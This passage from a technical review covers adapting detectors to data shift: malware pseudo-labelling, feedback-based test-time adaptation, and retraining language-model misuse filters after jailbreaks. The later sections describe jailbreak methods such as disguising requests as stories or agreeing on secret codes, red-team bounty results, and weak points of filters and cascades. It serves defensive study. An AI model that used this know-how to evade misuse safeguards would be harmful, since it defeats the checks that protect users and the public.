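For photographs, the slight change might be to mirror the image and the strong one to distort its colours. Neither makes sense for an Android app described by a list of ones and zeros, each recording whether the app has a certain permission or calls a certain function. Haque and colleagues therefore designed two other kinds of change for CITADEL. One flips each feature at random, with a probability of 1% for the slight change and 5% for the strong one, or about 12 and 58 flips on a list of 1,159 features. The other, masking, sets random features to zero.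 Taken literally, the published formula for masking would keep only 1% or 5% of the features, so a team that copies it should swap the probabilities of keeping a feature and setting it to zero.

F1 depends heavily on how many features are flipped. On seven years of Android apps, it was 90.2% with no flips, 93.5% when 1% of features were flipped, 80.9% at 30% and 14.6% at 50%. Without flips, the method is ordinary pseudo-labelling, so flipping 1% of features added about three points. Some of this gain may come from the slight changes CITADEL also makes to the labelled apps during training.

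CITADEL also applies contrastive learning to the labelled apps, which adds a third term to the loss:

L = L_labelled + λ L_unlabelled + μ L_contrastive

Haque and colleagues set λ to 1 and μ to 0.5. Each month, operators label the apps with the highest combined score for doubt and unfamiliarity, and the system continues training with this loss. It recalculates the pseudo-labels throughout training, so they can improve as the detector learns from the new human labels. Minnei and colleagues' intermediate retraining serves much the same purpose.

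The table shows average F1 in percent. The last column gives the scores for Chen, Ding and Wagner's contrastive method, described earlier, with the same monthly budget of 400.

| Dataset | Period | CITADEL, no new labels | CITADEL, 50 a month | CITADEL, 400 a month | Contrastive method, 400 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APIGraph | 2012–18 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 93.5 | 92.4 |
| Chen-AZ | 2019–21 | 59.4 | 72.7 | 82.7 | 75.5 |
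| LAMDA | 2013–25 | 30.9 | 70.9 | 77.7 | 43.0 |
| MaMaDroid | 2013–25 | 26.2 | 30.9 | 44.9 | 30.0 |

The paper's claim that CITADEL achieves its results with only 40% of the labels refers to the initial training data and excludes the 400 new labels added each month. The initial share could probably be smaller, since on APIGraph, with 400 labels a month, starting from 10% instead of 40% lowered F1 by only about half a point.

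The monthly budgets are also large for these datasets. MaMaDroid has about 10,000 apps a year in most years, so 400 labels cover nearly half of the apps in a typical month. Even with that many labels, CITADEL missed 53% of the malware and flagged 5% of the harmless apps. With one malicious app in ten, about half of its alerts would be false.

Haque and colleagues made the MaMaDroid dataset from apps in LAMDA, so the apps can't fully explain the much worse results. Malware is rarer in MaMaDroid, and the dataset describes each app by broad groups of functions instead of specific permissions and calls. Either difference could have made the malware harder to recognise. A team should therefore test the method on its own features before relying on the 77.7%.

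It is also unclear how much the unlabelled apps and their pseudo-labels contributed, because no version used the chosen human labels without them. The choice of which apps to label did make a large difference. F1 on LAMDA was 36.1% when operators labelled 400 random apps a month, and 75.7% when the apps were chosen by margin alone.

### ADAPT with 50 labels a month

Alam and colleagues did make that comparison for ADAPT, their self-training method with a separate confidence threshold for each class. Each month, operators label the 50 apps that the detector is least sure about. ADAPT then assigns pseudo-labels to the remaining apps that the detector classifies confidently, and retrains on everything together. As described in the paper, ADAPT doesn't retrain the detector between these two steps, so the pseudo-labels come from a detector that hasn't yet been trained on that month's human labels.

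ADAPT also trains on altered copies of its examples. To make each copy, it replaces some of an app's features with values from other apps of the same class. It keeps the copy only if the current detector still gives it the original label, because a strong alteration can make an example of one class look like the other.

The table shows average F1 in percent for XGBoost on two Android datasets:

| Method | 2020–21 | 2013–18 |
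|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 44.9 | 66.5 |
| ADAPT without new labels | 57.1 | 73.2 |
| 50 random labels a month | 62.5 | 79.2 |
| 50 uncertain labels a month | 81.3 | 88.7 |
| 50 uncertain labels a month and ADAPT | 81.7 | 89.4 |

Labelling 50 uncertain examples a month raised F1 far more than ADAPT alone did. Adding ADAPT to those labels raised it by a further 0.4 and 0.7 points. The 50 monthly labels also beat retraining on every true label, which reached F1 scores of 68.3 and 85.5. More labels shouldn't normally make a detector worse, but Alam and colleagues tuned the two experiments separately, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

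F1 rose only slightly on the older apps, but the two error rates changed more. The share of missed malware fell from 15.8% to 9.6%, while the false positive rate rose from 0.36% to 0.79%. In the running example, changes of this size would mean about 60 more attacks caught and 430 more false alarms a month. A team with spare hours for reviewing alerts might accept the extra false alarms, but it could also have caught more attacks by lowering the old detector's threshold, and the experiment doesn't show which would have caught more.

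Pseudo-labels helped more with identifying malware families. With labels for 50 uncertain samples a month and ten known families, adding ADAPT raised F1 from 77.1% to 83.8% on one Windows dataset and from 83.2% to 85.5% on another. But ADAPT can't add a family that nobody has labelled. In a test without new labels, the ADAPT classifier classified 9.8% of the samples from five unseen families as harmless and tended to assign the rest to known families.

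### Learning from right-or-wrong answers

Operators can also help a detector that adapts while it works. Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Adaptation with Binary Feedback*, ask people only whether the model's answer is right. This saves time when there are many classes. They cite a 2010 study in which people took 11.7 seconds to choose among 50 classes and were wrong 12.7% of the time. People took 1.6 seconds to judge whether two images showed the same class, and were wrong 0.8% of the time.

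Their method, BiTTA, classifies each image several times with random parts of the network switched off and averages the probabilities. It asks about the three images in each batch of 64 for which the average gives the least support to the model's normal answer. It then assigns rewards:

- +1 if a person says the answer is right
- −1 if a person says the answer is wrong
- +1 without asking anyone, if the normal answer is also the most likely one in the average
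- 0 for all other images

Training raises the probability of answers with a reward of +1 and lowers the probability of those with −1. If π is the average probability of the model's answer, the loss to minimise is

L = −a × mean(log π, right) + a × mean(log π, wrong) − b × mean(log π, agreed)

where a and b set the balance between human answers and the model's own. The method keeps a batch's worth of recent right and wrong answers and reuses them, because three new ones are too few to train on.

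On small photographs with 15 kinds of severe damage, one after another, BiTTA got 87.2% right, compared with 57.2% for the unchanged model. Learning only from the model's agreement with itself gave 82.6%, and learning only from the human answers gave 58.9%. Recomputing the normalisation statistics alone gave 78.4%. If the version with only human answers also recomputed these statistics, as BiTTA does, then training on a few hard cases undid most of the gain from recomputing them.

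Most of the improvement here came from the unlabelled images, whereas in the malware tests it came from the human labels. This is probably because the data changed in different ways. Noise and blur make familiar objects harder to recognise, but the model still gets many of them right, while new malware can make the detector give wrong answers with high confidence.

Lee and colleagues report that their method, BiTTA, improved accuracy by an average of 13.3 points over rival methods that received the same number of right-or-wrong answers, but its margin over the best rival on the three sets of damaged photographs was only 1.0 to 3.4 points. The rivals received answers about random images, while BiTTA selected its own, so some of its lead may come from the selection. On the set with 100 classes, Tent's accuracy with human answers fell to 20.9%, below the unchanged model's 33.2%, so a little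 feedback doesn't reliably prevent collapse.

For a detector with two classes, learning that a prediction is wrong also reveals the right label, so asking only whether the prediction is right saves no work. BiTTA's own rewards would also do harm in the running example. If the detector scores a new attack at 0.08 every time, its predictions agree, and BiTTA gives the wrong answer, "harmless", a reward of +1. The method would better suit a model that names objects in sonar images, but Lee and colleagues tested it only on ordinary image collections. Three answers per 64 items would also mean about 4,700 answers a month in the running example.

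### Why ADAPT gained where other self-training lost

Without any new human labels, ADAPT improved most detectors, while Minnei and colleagues found that self-training made them worse. Several differences could explain this:

| | ADAPT | Minnei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which items get pseudo-labels | Those above a confidence threshold that adapts for each class | The most confident 10% to 80% of each batch |
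| Earlier pseudo-labels | Dropped each month | Kept in the training data |
| Extra training examples | Altered copies and blends | None |
| Settings | Tuned on labelled data | Fixed quotas, all reported |
| False positive rate | Free to change | Fixed at 1% |
| Android baseline (support vector machine) | F1 of 33.8 and 66.3 | F1 of 80.0 |

The results for Windows conflict less than they seem to. Both papers tested random forests on EMBER, and ADAPT didn't help them in the ADAPT paper either, where F1 was 86.3 before and 86.2 after. The gains on EMBER in that paper were about one point each for XGBoost and a neural network. Minnei and colleagues used only the random forest on EMBER and combined two yearly releases, which adds a sudden change in the data where one release ends and the next begins.

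The Android results do conflict. ADAPT raised the F1 of a support vector machine by 7 and 14 points, while simple self-training lowered it by 1 to 9 points. ADAPT had much more room to improve, because its unchanged detectors had trained on a single year of apps and missed 40% and 77% of the malware, compared with 25% for the unchanged detector in Minnei and colleagues' test.

The false positive rate was not held fixed, which explains some of ADAPT's gains but not all. For XGBoost on the older Android apps, the rate rose from 0.97% to 2.26%, so part of the improvement came from flagging more apps. But for the random forest on the same apps, the rate stayed at 0.34% while the share of malware missed fell from 67% to 46%.

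Thresholds probably matter too. On the older Android apps, ADAPT started from thresholds of 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. It therefore rarely trained the detector on malware mislabelled as harmless, but it mislabelled more harmless apps as malware. A quota of 80% forces the system to label items it is unsure about. But even a quota of 10% did harm on the Windows data, so loose quotas can't fully explain the harm.

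The most important difference may be how the methods handle old pseudo-labels. According to its published algorithm, ADAPT trains each month on only the original human labels and that month's pseudo-labels. A mistake from March is no longer in the training data in April, although it may have influenced the April detector. Minnei and colleagues kept all the old pseudo-labels, including every early mistake. With a quota of 10% and batches of equal size, after ten updates there are as many pseudo-labels as human labels from the first month.

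Neither paper tested this directly, but Alam and colleagues removed parts of ADAPT one at a time and measured the effect on six months of Android apps. Replacing the adaptive thresholds lowered F1 by between 0.3 and 4 points, depending on the model, and leaving out the altered copies lowered it by about 1 point or less. No single part was essential for every model.

ADAPT's theoretical support is weak as well. The theory assumes that the data change gradually and the share of malware stays constant, and even then its upper limit on the error at least doubles with each update. After a year of monthly updates, the limit is almost useless. A team that wants to use pseudo-labels should therefore rerun its own past monthly updates with and without them, dropping old pseudo-labels each time, and compare recall at the same false positive rate.

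### Matching the method to the budget and the shift

The table gives a starting point. Its entries for gradual change and damaged images are based on the experiments above, while the rest are inferred from what each method assumes. A budget between 2% and 5% is borderline, so a team should add pseudo-labels only if they help in its own replay.

| Kind of shift | No new labels | Up to about 2% of items labelled | 5% to 10% labelled |
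|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change in software | ADAPT, if there are labelled months for tuning | Human labels chosen by BADGE, retraining, then a few pseudo-labels; CITADEL for a neural network with yes-or-no features | Human labels alone |
| Noise, blur or new surroundings in images | Test-time adaptation beside an unchanged copy | BiTTA with fewer questions, after a trial | BiTTA, if there are many classes |
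| Label shift | Corrected scores, if recall is known to be stable | An audit and a new threshold | An audit and a new threshold |
| Concept shift | No suitable method | Relabelled old examples, then pseudo-labels from the retrained detector | Relabelled old examples and new human labels |
| New class or rare new attack | No suitable method | Targeted and random human labels; pseudo-labels only after an audit shows that the detector recognises the attack | The same, with more human labels |

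## Updating language-model misuse filters from a handful of examples

Pseudo-labels don't help detect a rare new attack until operators have labelled enough examples for the detector to recognise it. Teams that protect language models often have to act sooner, sometimes on a single confirmed case. They can use another language model to write more examples of the attack.

The detector here is a misuse filter, which is often a language model itself. An input filter checks a user's request before the protected model answers, and an output filter checks the answer, in some systems while the model is still writing it. When the filter flags something, the user usually gets a refusal without an operator reviewing the case first. If the 100,000 items in the running example were requests, a false positive rate of 1% would mean refusing 990 harmless ones a month, and most misuse filters have to stay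 well below that rate.

New misuse can be a jailbreak, which disguises a forbidden request in a new way, or a request on a subject the rules didn't cover. Confirmed examples help most with jailbreaks. For a new subject, someone has to decide what to forbid and then rewrite the rules.

### From one confirmed case to a retrained filter

The response to a new jailbreak has four steps:

1. An operator confirms that the model gave a harmful answer, and notes what the user wanted and how the user disguised the request.
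2. A language model writes variants that keep the disguise but ask for other forbidden things.
3. The team retrains the filter on the confirmed case, the variants and many harmless requests.
4. The team resets the threshold and counts false alarms on harmless requests that the filter hasn't trained on.

Each variant's label comes from a person's judgment of the original case, which makes it more trustworthy than a pseudo-label. But the method also copies any mistake in that judgment to every variant. If an operator wrongly confirms a harmless request as misuse and the model writes 1,000 variants of it, the filter trains on 1,001 wrong labels. Anyone who plants false reports can exploit this.

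The variants need checking too. The model that generates them sometimes produces refusals or off-topic text, and *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, recommends removing these. It also recommends confirming that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards.

The choice of harmless training examples matters as much. Suppose the confirmed case hides a forbidden request in a short story. If the harmless examples are all plain questions, the filter can learn to block stories, much as the airport detector learned to ignore everything in real luggage. The training data should therefore include harmless stories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a filter whose written rules list legitimate uses, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The filter's training data include harmless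 requests that share the subject and vocabulary of harmful ones but differ in intent.

A team can also decide to block a type of disguise regardless of what it hides. For example, the filters that Sharma and colleagues built block any attempt to agree on a secret code with the model. An operator should make this choice deliberately, because a filter that learns to do this by accident will block harmless users without anyone having considered whether that is acceptable.

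Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many harmless requests. If the permitted rate is 0.05%, a filter operating at that rate would refuse an average of two or three out of 5,000 harmless requests, too few to tell whether the rate had doubled. With 100,000 requests, it would refuse about 50 at the permitted rate and 100 at twice that rate, so the two would rarely be confused by chance.

### The Rapid Response benchmark

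Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested this approach on models that are now old, including GPT-4o. They observed that attackers had publicly broken even the best defences within hours of release, so they measured how well a filter recovers after a failure rather than looking for a defence that never fails.

The benchmark contained six jailbreak strategies. The filter's developers saw one or a few successful examples of each, and a language model then wrote 1,000 variants per strategy. For each variant, the model summarised how the example worked, then applied the same approach to a different forbidden request. The tests used both new requests in the same style and altered versions of each strategy, since real attackers adapt once a defence changes.

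Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the examples and variants:

| Method | What changes after a confirmed case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The team retrains the language model that serves as the input filter | Best on both similar and altered attacks |
| Regex | A language model writes text patterns, and the system blocks requests that match | Strong on similar attacks, much weaker on altered ones |
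| Embedding | The team trains a simple classifier on numerical summaries of requests | Lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | The filter gets the five most similar known attacks along with each request | Held up better on altered attacks than regex or embedding did |
| Defense prompt | The system adds a short text to each request before the model answers | Sometimes did better on altered attacks than on similar ones |

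Fine-tuning the guard on one example of each attack strategy cut the success rate of similar attacks by 99.6%, or more than 240-fold, and that of altered attacks by 93.6%, or more than 15-fold. In the running example, the detector misses 240 of the 300 new attacks. If misses fell by the same factors, it would miss one while the attackers changed nothing and about 16 after they adapted.

Those factors may not carry over to real attackers. The altered attacks were all versions of the six strategies the filter had trained on, so the benchmark doesn't show how the filter would do against a strategy nobody had reported. A language model also judged which attacks had succeeded, so the experiment left out the work an operator has to do to find and confirm the first case.

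Much of the improvement came from the variants. When the filter trained on the single examples alone, attacks of both kinds still succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per strategy, this fell to about 1.3%. The researchers repeated the original examples to make both training sets the same size, so the gain came from variety. Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less. The success rate was about 40% lower with the strongest model tested than with the weakest, though it did not fall steadily as the models got stronger.

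### What happened to harmless requests

All five methods made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues measured this on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and considered the increases acceptable. Guard fine-tuning had a minimal effect, partly because they reset its threshold to keep the refusal rate at its previous level.

Suppose the old filter refused 50 of 10,000 harmless requests. The team resets the threshold by scoring the same requests with the new filter and choosing a value that only the 50 highest scores exceed. If the new filter still catches more attacks than the old one, it has become better at telling attacks from harmless requests, rather than just refusing more of everything.

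WildChat was an easy test, however. The filter's harmless training requests came from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this probably helped. Moderation software had also removed inappropriate conversations from the collection, so it probably contained few of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests that a retrained filter is most likely to refuse.

### When a quick repair comes too late

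Retraining a filter after a jailbreak appears works only if the jailbreak does little damage before the filter is updated. Peng and colleagues therefore consider it better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges with the model than to cases where one answer could cause serious harm. The team running the filter also has to learn of the jailbreak early, through monitoring or rewards for people who report one. Attackers who know how the filter learns might design attacks to get around it, and the benchmark didn't test such attacks.

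Peng and colleagues measured how few examples a filter needs, but not how long the whole response takes. Generating more examples and training the filter on them may well take less time than finding the original case, which an operator has to do first.

### Writing rules instead of collecting examples

With Constitutional Classifiers, a team can train misuse filters without a confirmed case of misuse. The team writes a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of harmful and harmless kinds of request. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes acquiring restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes explaining school chemistry. A language model writes requests and answers for every category, and software then translates, rephrases and disguises them to add variety. The team trains an input filter and an output filter on this data and a pool of ordinary harmless text. To cover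 a new kind of misuse, the team adds a category, generates new data and retrains.

Sharma and colleagues first tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, offering up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to count as a success. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable in practice, and a filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks by default.

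An improved version, trained on rules about chemical weapons, was much more usable. It cut the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Refusals of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. The evidence for this version's robustness is weaker than for the prototype's because the human attackers had worked against the prototype.

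An average refusal rate can also obscure high rates for particular users. The filters blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations that the model would otherwise have answered, 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry questions, and 1.5% of easier ones. Larger filters made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. A team should set a separate limit on refusals of harmless requests close to the forbidden subject, because chemists are too few to affect the overall rate much.

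Including the harmless half of the rules also improved robustness to attacks by more than 40%. A filter that confuses school chemistry with weapons needs a high threshold to avoid refusing students, and a high threshold lets more attacks through. In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues also reduced false alarms by finding subjects that the filter refused too often, adding them to the harmless list and retraining. Operators can use the same method to act on complaints from users.

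### A cheaper filter in two stages

The output filter in the 2025 system read the model's answer without the request, so a harmful answer could look harmless if its meaning depended on the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solved this with a filter that reads both together. The new filter was more robust but needed 50% more compute, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

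Their solution was a cascade, in which a cheap filter checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to an expensive one. If c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the two filters per exchange and r is the share passed on, then

average cost = c₁ + r × c₂

In one version, the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second filter on everything. The final version replaced the first filter with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the protected model computes anyway. The probe uses almost no extra compute and passed on 5.5% of traffic, so the average fell to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier version's.

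For exchanges that reach the second stage, the system combines both opinions:

z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_filter

where z is the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), of a score p. If the probe gives an exchange 0.90 and the second filter gives it 0.30, the combined score is 0.70. Combining them helps because the two make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each system. They counted a jailbreak as serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

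| System | Computing cost relative to the older system | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter for request and answer together | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. The last row is based on a single serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, attackers would find about four on average in that many attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time. Experts working outside the reward programme also broke the version of the two-stage system without the probe, though it took considerable effort and automated tools.

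The paper compares the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The fairer comparison is with the 0.073% in the table, and the two-stage system without a probe refused even fewer requests. Still, 0.05% would mean only 50 refusals in 100,000 requests. Cunningham and colleagues measured it in a shadow deployment, running the filter on a month of real traffic without letting it block anything. This is a good way to count false alarms before release.

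A cascade makes updates slightly harder. If the probe misses a new jailbreak, the exchange never reaches the second filter, so retraining only the second filter wouldn't help. The probe also depends on the activations of one model, so the team has to train a new probe whenever it changes the protected model.

### Filters that read the policy

Some filters need no retraining when the rules change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available language models that take a written policy and a piece of content, reason about how the policy applies, and output a decision. A games forum could write a policy on posts about cheating, read the filter's reasoning on posts it misclassifies, and reword the policy the same day.

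This suits concept shift because nobody has to relabel old examples, as they would for an ordinary classifier or for the case library that Lu and colleagues used. But the filter's initial training still requires human judgments. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching experts' decisions. OpenAI says that changing a policy with this tool is faster than retraining a classifier, but gives no figure. The company often starts a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns the real risks.

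The main drawback is that safety reasoning takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of the total in some of OpenAI's launches. To limit this, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out content on sensitive subjects such as biology, and sends only that content to Safety Reasoner. Changing the policy text therefore has no effect on misuse that these classifiers don't pass on. A team that adds a new subject to the policy should check that the classifiers recognise it.

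Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the larger model scored 46.3% for accuracy on OpenAI's internal test, against 43.2% for the much bigger GPT-5. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counted as correct only if the model was right under every policy at once. With five policies and independent errors, 86% accuracy on each would give about 47%. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate than its safety models.

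In the Constitutional Classifiers study, trained filters stopped more jailbreaks than a larger model given only written instructions. They also refused less harmless traffic and cost less to run. Adding 32 examples to the instructions didn't close the gap. The larger model had no special training in applying policies, and current models are much stronger, so the gap may be smaller now.

### Choosing between the three routes

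| | Retraining on variants | Training from written rules | Reading a policy at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | A few confirmed cases | Descriptions of harmful and harmless requests | The policy text |
| Work before release | Generate variants, retrain, test | Generate examples, retrain, test | Test |
| Running cost | Same as the existing filter | 23.7% extra in 2025; far less with a probe | Up to 16% of all computing |
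| Evidence on accuracy | Misses cut 15-fold or more on known strategies | Under 5% of automated jailbreaks succeeded in 2025; one serious jailbreak in 198,000 human attempts in 2026 | Good with few labels; a trained classifier can be better with many |
| Best suited to | A new disguise | A lasting subject with heavy traffic | A new or changing policy |

These figures come from different tests with different attacks, so they aren't a basis for ranking the three routes. The routes work well together. When a new subject of misuse appears, a team could change the policy text at once and accept the higher cost for a while. The policy-reading filter would then label examples to train a faster one, while operators check a sample. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they trained their probe on a larger filter's scores, which worked about as well as training on the original labels.

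When a request gets past the filter in a new disguise, the filter needs training on variants of the known examples, because the policy already forbids the request and the filter only failed to recognise it. Adding a description of the disguise to the policy may help in the meantime.

### Filters and the release of new models

As of late 2026, Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models (its most capable ones) until it can improve its misuse classifiers, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* by Amodei (2026), who heads the company. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the reason, which was that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require."

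The announcement came ten months after *Constitutional Classifiers++* described its filter as ready for production. The statements are compatible. The earlier tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while the recent concerns include hacking, where security staff ask many of the same questions as attackers. A filter can also fall below the required standard without becoming less accurate. If a new model makes each successful attack ten times as harmful, the filter has to let through a tenth as many attacks to keep the expected harm the same.

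Relying on quick repairs is also harder to justify as models become more capable. Once a single answer could do serious harm, the team has to find the jailbreaks itself before release and use the variants and written rules to prepare the filter for them.

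## Retraining, testing and releasing the new version

Generated variants, written rules and operators' labels affect a trained detector only after the team retrains it and deploys the new version. The team has to decide when to retrain, whether to build on the old model, and which data to keep. It then has to check that the new version is better than the old one, including on threats the old one already caught.

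### On a schedule or after an alarm

Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, compared three policies on streams of data that changed halfway through. The first retrained at fixed intervals, the second whenever the recent error rate exceeded a threshold, and the third whenever a statistical test called ADWIN found a change in the error rate. Each policy could retrain only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier on artificial data after the change:

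| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Switching back and forth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule performed best by a wide margin except when the data kept switching, where the difference could be due to chance. It also performed best on real network traffic and loan data. The error threshold used up 66% to 77% of its retrainings before the data had changed. ADWIN used only 30% of its retrainings when the change was gradual, because it detects change from a sharp contrast between earlier and later errors.

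The error threshold was set too low in this comparison, though. The policy retrained when the error rate over the last 200 items exceeded 27%. The normal rate was 23.8%, and chance alone moves a rate measured on 200 items by about three points, so false alarms would have been common. When each retraining took longer, the policy reacted to fewer false alarms, and its accuracy after a sudden change rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, about the same as the schedule's. A well-set alarm may therefore do as well as a schedule, but setting it well is difficult, especially when threats are rare. On card payments of which 3.5% were fraudulent, ADWIN used up its whole budget on false alarms in 51 of 54 configurations.

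The malware comparison described earlier also slightly favoured retraining on a schedule. *Fast & Furious* (2022) is more favourable to retraining in response to alarms, but its experiments mainly compare what to do after an alarm. In those experiments, retraining the whole system, including the part that turns apps into features, worked better than updating only the classifier.

Dasari found that the choice of policy hardly mattered if the model also learned from each item right after classifying it. This requires having the correct label for every item immediately, but operators in the running example label only about 2,200 of 100,000 items.

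A schedule also has to leave enough time for each update. In one of Dasari's settings, retraining was due every 500 steps but took 520, so the system skipped every other retraining and completed only about 10 of the planned 20. A team that retrains monthly but needs five weeks to train, test and release has the same problem.

### How often to retrain

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, treat the timing as a question of cost:

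total cost = retrainings × cost of one retraining + errors × cost of one error

Suppose retraining and testing a detector takes 40 analyst-days. The detector misses no extra attacks in its first month, five in its second, ten in its third and so on, and each extra missed attack takes two analyst-days to clean up.

| Retraining every | Retraining cost per month | Clean-up per month | Total per month |
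|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 40 days | 0 days | 40 days |
| 2 months | 20 days | 5 days | 25 days |
| 3 months | 13.3 days | 10 days | 23.3 days |
| 4 months | 10 days | 15 days | 25 days |

Retraining every three months is cheapest here, but monthly retraining would be cheapest if each missed attack cost ten times as much. Drift alarms don't account for these costs, and Regol and colleagues found that the alarms trigger retraining far too often when it is expensive. Their own method uses the records of a few earlier models to forecast how accurate the current model and a retrained one would be. It had lower costs than the alternatives on seven datasets.

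A team on a fixed schedule can still retrain early after an audit if it keeps one or two retrainings in reserve. Dasari suggests a similar combination but did not test it.

### Starting afresh or continuing from the old model

A neural network can start training from random weights (a cold start) or from the weights of the previous version (a warm start). A warm start is faster, but it can produce a worse model. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained a network on half of a collection of small photographs and then on the whole collection. It classified 74.4% of new photographs correctly, while a network trained on the whole collection from a cold start classified 78.0% correctly. Both fitted their training data equally well, so the training error did not show the difference. Logistic regression, a simpler linear method, did almost as well from a warm start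 as from a cold one.

Early in the second round, the unfamiliar photographs produced much larger corrections to the weights than the familiar ones did. Ash and Adams' remedy is to shrink every old weight and add a little random noise before training continues:

new starting weight = λ × old weight + noise, with λ between 0 and 1

With λ = 0.6, a weight of 2.0 becomes 1.2 plus noise. The network keeps most of what it has learned but is less confident, so old and new examples influence it more equally. This closed the gap while still saving training time. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) explores another remedy, raising the learning rate again when new data arrive.

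*Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* reports the opposite result, with warm starts beating cold ones. The two findings may be compatible. In the photograph experiment, the old and new halves were random samples of the same collection, so there was no reason to favour the new half. The malware study added a small number of new labels to a large set of old ones, and the new labels contained information the detector lacked. A warm start gives unfamiliar examples extra influence, which could be an advantage there.

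If training takes only minutes or hours, the team can train one version each way and keep the better one.

### Which data to keep

The team can train on everything it has labelled, which *Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) calls the full-history approach, or on a sliding window of recent items.

If the team in the running example retrains on its full history of labels, old examples can swamp those of a new attack. After three years of 2,200 labels a month, the team has 79,200 labelled items. If 65 of them are examples of the new attack, they make up 0.08% of the full history, but would make up 0.5% of a six-month window of 13,200 items. A window also removes labels that no longer apply, though too slowly after a policy change.

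*Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) warns that retraining on a window of recent data discards old behaviour that may reappear, and that the window can contain too many apps of one type and too few of another. In the sonar simulation described earlier, a window of only ten images made the detector worse.

### Forgetting and replay

A network that trains only on new data can lose the ability to recognise old classes, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the detector recognises a spyware family by its habit of sending text messages. This month's data include no spyware, but many harmless apps have started to send text messages with login codes. Training on this month's data alone lowers the weight the detector gives to text messages, because that removes false alarms. Without spyware in the data, training doesn't penalise the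 detector for missing spyware, so the detector starts to miss that family.

Replay prevents much of this by mixing stored examples of old classes into the new training data. The training loss becomes

L = L_new + c × L_old

where L_old is the penalty for mistakes on the stored examples and c sets their weight. With old spyware in the mix, the detector has to find a feature that separates it from the harmless apps, such as sending the messages at night.

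*On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification* (2022) took methods for preventing forgetting, most of them from research on images, and tested them on Android and Windows malware. According to *MADAR* (2025), replay did better than the other methods, but they all fell short because malware is more varied than images and changes in different ways.

Replay requires a rule for choosing what to store. *MalCL* (2025) distinguishes exact replay, which keeps real examples within a fixed memory budget, from generative replay, which uses a second model to produce artificial examples of the old data. Generative replay is useful when a team is not allowed to keep the originals, for instance because they contain customers' messages, but the artificial examples can be wrong. With exact replay, a random selection would consist mostly of harmless items and common malware families.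 Reserving space for 50 examples of each family takes little storage (5,000 examples for 100 families) and keeps the rare ones represented.

The US Navy has asked for detectors that avoid forgetting. *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a 2023 Navy SBIR request for proposals from small companies, seeks algorithms that learn from the decisions of operators reviewing sonar and camera data. The algorithms should adjust quickly to all known environments, including the newest, "without affecting prior performance". The main aim is to cut false alarms in coastal waters, where current detectors have trouble with marine life. The request describes a goal rather than a working system. The Navy plans to check the results against known targets, which is essential because operators make mistakes.

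### Resetting the threshold

A retrained detector gives different scores, so the old threshold no longer has the same effect. Scores tend to rise if the new training data contain a larger share of harmful items, which happens when most labels come from alerts. In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, a study of how to test malware detectors, a linear Android detector missed 21% fewer malicious apps over four years when malware made up 55% of its training data instead of 10%. But its false alarms rose from 3,201 to 12,053.

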